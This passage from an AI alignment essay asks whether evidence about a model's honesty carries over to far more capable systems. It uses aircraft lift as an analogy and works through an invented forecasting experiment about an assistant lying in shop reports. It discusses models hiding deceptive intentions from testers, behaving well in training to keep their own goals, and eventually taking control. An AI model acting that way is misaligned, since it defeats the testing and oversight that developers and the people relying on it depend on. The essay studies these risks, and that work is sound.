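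Some alignment researchers reply that the change will be gradual, because developers release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and given somewhat more responsibility. If the models were becoming more inclined to deceive people, smaller failures would appear first and grow over several generations. That would give researchers time to learn which methods keep working as models improve.

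This is a good reason to expect warnings, but it depends on the failures staying visible. Suppose that on some scale of capability, models can reliably hide bad intentions from level 50 and could take control from level 80. Researchers can then study deceptive models only below 50, where models hide their intentions poorly, but they need methods that work up to 80. Just below 50, researchers would miss many of the deceptive models and might mistake better hiding for better values. Gradual progress doesn't solve this, because capability can rise smoothly through both levels.

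#### Good behavior in current models

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic argued that current models hadn't yet faced the difficult version of the alignment problem, though he agreed that most of them were pretty well aligned. People could still read what a model had done and judge whether it was acceptable. The misaligned models that researchers had found were also easy to recognize, since they often stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning.

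Hubinger was most concerned about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where gaining resources and influence helps a system succeed. At the time, he thought developers had done little training of this kind. A system with long-term goals of its own would have a reason to behave well in training so that developers didn't change those goals. He also argued that greater capability can change which character training selects. A weak model does badly when it tries to act like a superintelligence, so training discourages the attempt, but a strong model might do it well. Training may then no longer favor the character that testers studied in the weaker model.

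Jan Leike, another Anthropic researcher, similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment work was still "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Such judgments can go out of date quickly, so researchers need to reconsider them with each new generation of models. Christiano's assessment in 2026 was already less favorable. He wrote that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent, and he gave a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before broadly superhuman AI.

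Hubinger also makes one of the best arguments for mechanistic evidence at this step. A more capable model can get better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clear that it also gets better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. Its behavior may therefore become less informative while its internal activity stays as informative as before. This is plausible if the testers' probes can still detect that thought in the more capable model.

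#### From birds to aircraft

An optimist can point out that good principles often work far beyond the cases in which people first observed them. The aerodynamics of bird flight also applies to airliners, though no bird can lift a ton. Some humans care about people and animals much less powerful than themselves. Until someone understands exactly how that concern develops, nobody can rule out that a similar process would work in a superhuman AI.

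The comparison is a good one, but it mostly shows what is missing. Engineers didn't predict airliners by plotting the weight of birds on a graph. They had a formula:

lift = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is speed, S is wing area, and C depends mainly on the wing's shape and angle. If a 4-kilogram goose had a thousand times the wing area and flew five times as fast, with ρ and C unchanged, the lift would be 25,000 times greater, enough to support 100 metric tons. This is an enormous extrapolation, and the formula justifies it because it says which quantities matter and how. Nobody has such a formula for honesty.

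The formula also has limits. Near the speed of sound, air compresses around the wing and C changes sharply. Studying geese would not have revealed this. Engineers discovered such effects in wind tunnels and test flights, and they could tolerate losing some aircraft.

The optimist is right that not understanding the mechanism doesn't prove that good values will fail to carry over. But the owner of a thousand companies still needs a positive reason to hand them to the assistant.

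### How developers argue from tests now

Developers usually make a more limited argument than any of these. In the standard practice Jones and colleagues described in 2025, a developer collects test queries and treats a behavior as a risk if any output shows it. The developer has to assume that real use will resemble the tests and won't be so much larger that rare failures the tests missed will appear.

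Hubinger recommends strengthening that assumption by testing models on records of real high-stakes work, such as AI research inside a company. He expects models will eventually recognize these tests too, because the records come from the past and differ systematically from new work. He also supports control measures, which are meant to keep a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned.

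This is a reasonable case for using a model next month for similar work. It relies on the situation changing little and on people being able to contain a failure. Neither condition holds at distance 8, so the developer would need a different argument, even if every test result had been excellent.

### A frozen forecast

Researchers can test the forecasting method on a smaller step, even though they can't test its forecast for distance 8. They would study the assistant at distances 1 to 4 and write down a forecast for distance 5. Before running any tests at distance 5, they would freeze the forecast, the probes and their cutoffs, the list of failure causes, and the rule that turns internal readings into probabilities. Another group would forecast distance 5 from the same test results without looking inside the network.

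At distance 5, suppose the assistant runs ten shops, and auditors can still check each of its reports if they spend several days on it. The bending curve from the earlier example predicts lies in 30% of reports. The mechanistic forecast uses the assistant's expectation of being caught, which the testers read from its internal activity before it writes each report. It predicts lies in 1% of reports when the assistant expects to be caught and in 40% when it doesn't. These are invented results for 400 reports:

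| Internal reading | Reports | Behavioral forecast | Mechanistic forecast | Lies found by auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects to be caught | 100 | 30% | 1% | 3 (3%) |
| Doesn't expect to be caught | 300 | 30% | 40% | 111 (37%) |

Both forecasts come close to the total of 114 lies, so a graph of the averages would not separate them, but their Brier scores differ. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with a lie counting as 1 and an honest report as 0, so lower scores are better. The behavioral forecast scores 0.20 and the mechanistic one 0.18. This difference is about four standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

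The testers can also check another prediction of the mechanistic forecast. If the owner hires more auditors and the assistant comes to expect detection in half of all cases, lies should fall to about 20% with no change in the tasks. This extra prediction makes the forecast easier to refute than the curve, so passing the test would count in the forecast's favor.

Comparing a mechanistic forecast with a behavioral one is fair only if the behavioral forecast is strong. A mechanistic forecast that outperforms only a smooth line may add little. The behavioral forecast should be able to use everything visible in a situation, such as the sum involved and who reads the logs. In the parentheses experiments, a predictor that used only the models' settings was more accurate than the internal evidence on models like those already studied.

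The testers can also freeze a forecast for a more capable successor and apply it to the same range of situations. If they can't find the old mechanism in the new model, the forecast should count as a miss, since it depended on that mechanism. They should include some models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned, as Hubinger recommends for safety research generally. Otherwise the correct forecast may nearly always be that nothing goes wrong, and both groups will get it right.

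If the mechanistic forecasts succeed 20 times out of 20, that would be a good reason to trust them over a smooth curve where the two disagree. It could also justify another step of about the same size, if people still check the work and can stop it. But if the 20 steps are independent and similar, the calculation used for clean tests gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance that the next forecast will fail, which is far too high for a step where failure would be permanent.

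The bound also applies only to steps like the 20 that succeeded. All 20 ended in situations where auditors could still find the lies and the assistant could not have taken control, so even a much longer record of such steps would not test the step to distance 8. A miss is easier to interpret, because it would show the testers where their account of the assistant's honesty stops working, at a distance where they can still find out why.
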